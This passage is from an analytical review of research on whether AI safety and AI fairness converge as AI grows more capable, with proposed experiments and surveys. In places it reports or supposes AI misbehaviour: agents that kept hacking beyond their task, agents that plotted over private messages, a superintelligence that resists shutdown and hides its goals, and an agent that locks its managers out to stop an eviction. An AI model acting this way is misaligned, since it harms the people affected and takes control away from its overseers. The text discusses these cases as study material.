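Groups or whole societies bear most of these harms, but some come from a single system, such as a video recommender, while others, such as gradual disempowerment, result from many separate decisions to delegate. Chan and colleagues therefore give fairness researchers a reason to study problems that safety researchers already worry about. They also want to combine the fields' remedies, using audits and published documentation alongside limits on computing power. They suggest that regulators could ban systems above a set level of agency from areas such as health care or criminal justice.

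Some fairness researchers object that describing software as an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues reply that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so responsibility can stay with whoever delegated the task. Another objection is that many AI products do not work, which makes plans for highly capable agents premature. Chan and colleagues answer that companies keep deploying systems that fail, and that the people most at risk have little say in whether they do.

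Their forecast about technology has held up well. In 2023 they could point to early tools such as AutoGPT, which chained calls to a language model. Companies now use teams of agents. Fairness researchers have been slower to respond. In the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected up to July 2025, collusion among agents was still almost entirely a safety topic.

### Whether alignment carries over from one agent to a society

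Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives safety researchers a reason to pay more attention to groups and institutions. Großmann responds to positions like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". The part of the argument about groups has five steps.

1. Developers align a model with some target and treat this as a reason to deploy it.
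2. The model then interacts with other agents, and a group can behave in ways that its members would not behave alone.
3. Developers could test the group as well. But if they need a separate test, the assurance they had about the model did not carry over to the group.
4. An aligned group interacts with people, companies and laws, which change in response, so the same difficulty returns at the level of society.
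5. Developers therefore have to establish alignment again at each level, and no test of a model can show that its effects on society will be safe.

For the second step, Großmann cites several of the experiments on interacting agents described earlier. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative objective. Private messages could still lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals and perform worse as a group, though the agents did not always carry out what they had plotted.

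Großmann also describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The research organisation METR investigated it and found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but carried on, with one writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

Großmann concedes that the experiments define alignment in different ways and that none began with perfectly aligned agents. The experiments therefore show that imperfectly aligned agents can form worse groups. A critic could reply that the remedy is to align each agent better. Some evidence supports this, since the gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in two of three settings with a newer Claude model.

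For direct alignment, however, the claim can be supported without an experiment. In the imaginary town described earlier, every use of an AI system gave the user what she wanted, but everyone ended up worse off. Agents that serve different people perfectly can still produce a result that all those people would reject.

Even perfect social alignment does not guarantee the best outcome. Suppose two agents both want only what is best for society, and each must choose plan A or plan B. Society gains 10 units if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose B, both will choose B, and neither can improve the result by switching alone. If they can talk, they can agree on A, and neither has any reason to break the agreement. The agents already share the same values and only need to coordinate, which more capable agents might do better.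 But Großmann quotes a warning from Anthropic that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence".

Nearly perfect alignment also becomes less reassuring as teams grow. If each of 20 agents keeps a rule 99% of the time and their lapses are independent, at least one agent will break the rule in about 18% of tasks. If every agent always kept the rule, a team of any size would too. Real agents will probably never be that reliable, so the imperfect agents in the experiments may be the relevant case.

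The step in the argument from groups to society relies on examples. In one, a small hacking group gives up on a target because it does not know the software. An AI assistant then explains the design, interprets logs and adapts some code. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they may make the attack possible. In another, AI makes it so easy to submit comments and applications that a public agency cannot cope. These examples are plausible and show that a model can pass its tests and still contribute to harm, but not how often this will happen or how serious it will be.

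Großmann's argument about AI alignment also draws on the fair machine learning research about feedback loops in predictive policing. This is a small example of the two fields coming to study the same problems.

If Großmann is right, safety researchers should test groups of agents and monitor effects on institutions, as some fairness researchers already try to do. The two fields would then test at the same level, but they would not necessarily share a target. Großmann doubts that a fixed target exists, partly because widespread use of AI may change the values by which people judge it.

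### Whether AI safety already includes fairness

Some philosophers think the two fields should never have been separate. *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. By this definition, research on biased hiring software would count as safety research, along with research on rogue superintelligence.

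They contrast this definition with two narrower ones. The first limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. As an example, they quote an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo, which warns that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The second limits AI safety to the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude much of the work on bias and the theoretical work on why an AI system might seek power.

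Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition better explains what existing research has in common. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Methods for interpreting a model or making it robust can help with either problem. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, when users found tricks that made it produce racist slurs or drug recipes. He urged people worried about racist AI and people worried about murderous AI to join forces, because AI companies did not know how to control their systems.

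Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a broad definition would prevent more harm. A research community that chooses projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent should do better than one that considers only projects about catastrophes, because it can fund everything the narrower community can and more. This is nearly true by definition, but it depends on people being able to estimate what each project will achieve. A project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, but no one could measure so small a change in risk. A funder might reasonably fear that such a project would lose out to one that had demonstrably saved 100 people, and so keep a separate budget for catastrophic risks.

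They reply to a related worry that work on catastrophes will still get priority if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect it does not, but a researcher who fears extinction would dispute this. A shared definition therefore does not resolve the disagreement about priorities.

The definition might also seem trivially broad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it excludes a lot of AI research, including much work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish. This answers the objection well, but it weakens the claim that safety includes fairness. A rejected job applicant may want an explanation because she thinks she is entitled to one, even if it prevents no future harm. The definition covers research that reduces wrongful rejections, but not necessarily research on what the employer owes her afterwards.

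Classifying all harms as safety problems also does not make it possible to assess them in the same way. Fearnley and colleagues kept systemic harm out of AI safety because engineers have no good methods for identifying and evaluating it. A new definition would not provide those methods, although it might lead more people to develop them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams and that the same conferences publish both kinds of work. A company could follow this advice and still train its models only to satisfy their users.

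### Why greater capability could keep the fields apart

As AI systems become more capable, the failure of a single one could do more damage. Häggström (2024) sets out the standard argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People can probably build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take control of the world, and may do so soon. Unless they align it very carefully, its goals could differ from theirs. Almost any goal would give it reasons to resist being switched off, to acquire resources and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act.

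If that argument is correct, a single system would harm everyone. Safety researchers would then have good reason to concentrate on that system's goals and internal workings. How it treats different groups of loan applicants, or how it cooperates with weaker agents, would seem much less urgent.

Whether greater capability brings the framings together depends largely on whether other systems could contain one that fails. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, illustrates this with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects advances to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead, and expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems. He thinks the risks are overstated, but on his account safety would depend on the interaction of many systems, which favours testing them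 together. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that a single existential failure would allow no second chance.

Greater capability might also make the choice between targets more important. *Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safe AI and morally aligned AI are different goals, and that avoiding large-scale harm should come first when they conflict. Suppose one of the letting company's agents locks its managers out of the system to prevent an unjust eviction. It may have done the right thing for the tenant, but an agent that will do this is harder to control. A more capable agent could do more good or more harm by acting this way.

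Engineers have another reason to keep the targets separate, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Recommendations from AI ethics, such as calls for justice or inclusion, can be too general to build into a model's training. Even precise goals can be hard to combine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that learning a model that is both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone.

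Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems, but they think some disagreements between the fields cannot be resolved and reflect legitimate differences in values. One concerns who should control AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run and modify the model. Safety papers tend to stress that this makes misuse easier, while papers that draw on AI ethics stress that withholding the weights leaves a few companies in control of AI. A more capable model increases both dangers, so progress in AI favours neither side.

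The critic Émile Torres rejects the goal of building superintelligence. According to Häggström, Torres considers it an inherently Western and colonial project, and expects safety researchers who now want to slow down to join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Torres would therefore see even a superintelligence that its makers fully controlled as a defeat, though it would satisfy many safety researchers.

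The gap in time horizons may be shrinking. Häggström suggests dropping the label "long-term" for safety research. In 2020 a leading forecast put the most likely arrival of transformative AI around the middle of the century, but by 2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years works on much the same timescale as someone who audits hiring software. The two may still disagree about priorities, and the urgency could make the safety researcher less willing to spend time on anything else.

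### Whether the conflict is mostly a misunderstanding

In a book chapter with the same title as the preprint, Häggström (2026) argues that the perceived conflict over attention and money comes mostly from misunderstandings. Häggström thinks the two fields would do better to unite against accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions.

The 2024 preprint explains why the competition may be partly imaginary. Interest in AI safety could draw attention to the effects of AI in general, which could benefit AI ethics. One analysis found that AI ethics gained substantial attention and resources in 2023, after two open letters made extinction a popular topic. In an experiment, people who first encountered safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Häggström does not consider this evidence conclusive, but it is consistent with the later headline experiments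 by Hoes and Gilardi.

Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, also finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and offers some psychological explanations that he admits are speculative. But the more basic issue the preprint identifies is whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström describes as an AI ethicist, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". An essay on the website OODA Loop rejects even the idea of a "schism" between the fields as ahistorical, and contrasts "fantasies" of AI going rogue with the harms people now do in the name of AI. These critics understand what safety researchers fear but think the fear is unfounded, so the disagreement is substantive.

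Häggström's claim is therefore more convincing about the struggle for attention than about the dispute over extinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise calls it simplistic to attribute the divide only to money and competition. Some of the hostility may come from treating each side as uniform. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that two opposing camps are a poor model of what people in the debate believe.

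More evidence might resolve some of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down podcast guests' arguments and find where optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts, compared with 11% about values. Disagreements about jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes. About a third of the disagreements over AI companions concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person, but the sample was too small to show that this share was unusual.

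If the same pattern held between the two fields, more capable AI could bring them closer by showing whose predictions were right. But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists. A fairness researcher and a safety researcher might both expect AI to do great damage and still disagree about which people to protect first.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide more direct evidence, although only from the 163 papers that did more than mention the other field. A language model classified each paper's attitude to the risks and remedies it discussed. Papers endorsed them 71% of the time, accepted them with conditions 26% of the time and disputed them only 1.4% of the time. This suggests less open conflict than one might expect from social media. However, the figures include papers endorsing their own field's concerns, and nobody independently checked the model's labels.

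### Observations that would tell the two forecasts apart

Future evidence could support one kind of convergence and count against another, so researchers would need to look for different signs of each.

| What could converge | Recent position | Sign of convergence | Sign of continued separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems studied | Only six of the 163 papers discussed whether systems that are safe alone are safe together | Both fields regularly study groups of agents and harms that build up slowly | Both fields study agents but keep to their traditional questions |
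| Level of testing | Most safety tests examine one model, and most hiring audits examine one system | Developers and regulators base decisions on tests of whole teams and of several companies' systems | Tests of groups remain research projects that affect few decisions |
| Optimisation target | None of the 59 papers that bridged the fields worked on robustness to attack | Developers train agents to take account of people who never use them | Developers train agents to serve operators and check for bias afterwards |
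| Priorities | The 2025 expert survey did not compare the two fields | Researchers from both fields would divide a fixed budget in similar ways | They would divide it differently even if they agreed about the risks |

Even if the fields clearly converge, greater capability might not be the cause. Funders could demand joint projects, or both fields could write about the same popular chatbots. If capability is the cause, the fields should converge most among researchers who study highly capable agents and least among those who study simple credit scores. Researchers could check this by adding newer papers to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection and sorting the papers by the type of system they examine.

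An experiment could also test Großmann's argument more directly than earlier experiments have. Researchers could choose a rule, test a model alone on 3,000 realistic tasks and continue only if it never broke the rule. They could then be about 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 tasks. If 50 such agents worked as a team and their lapses were independent, the rule would be broken in at most about 5% of team tasks. If the team broke it in 20% of tasks, interaction between the agents would be the likely reason, provided that their work in the team resembled the tasks they had passed alone. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the excess over 5% shrank, testing models one at a time would become more defensible. If it persisted or grew, safety researchers would have a strong reason to test groups.

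A survey could test whether the fields differ in values or only in forecasts by asking researchers from both to divide $100 million between catastrophic risks and present harms. They would answer twice, first assuming that superintelligence will arrive within five years and carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, then assuming that it will not arrive this century. If the two groups gave similar answers under each assumption, their present disagreement would be mainly about forecasts, and events could eventually settle it. If their answers still differed, more capable AI would not be enough to make them agree.
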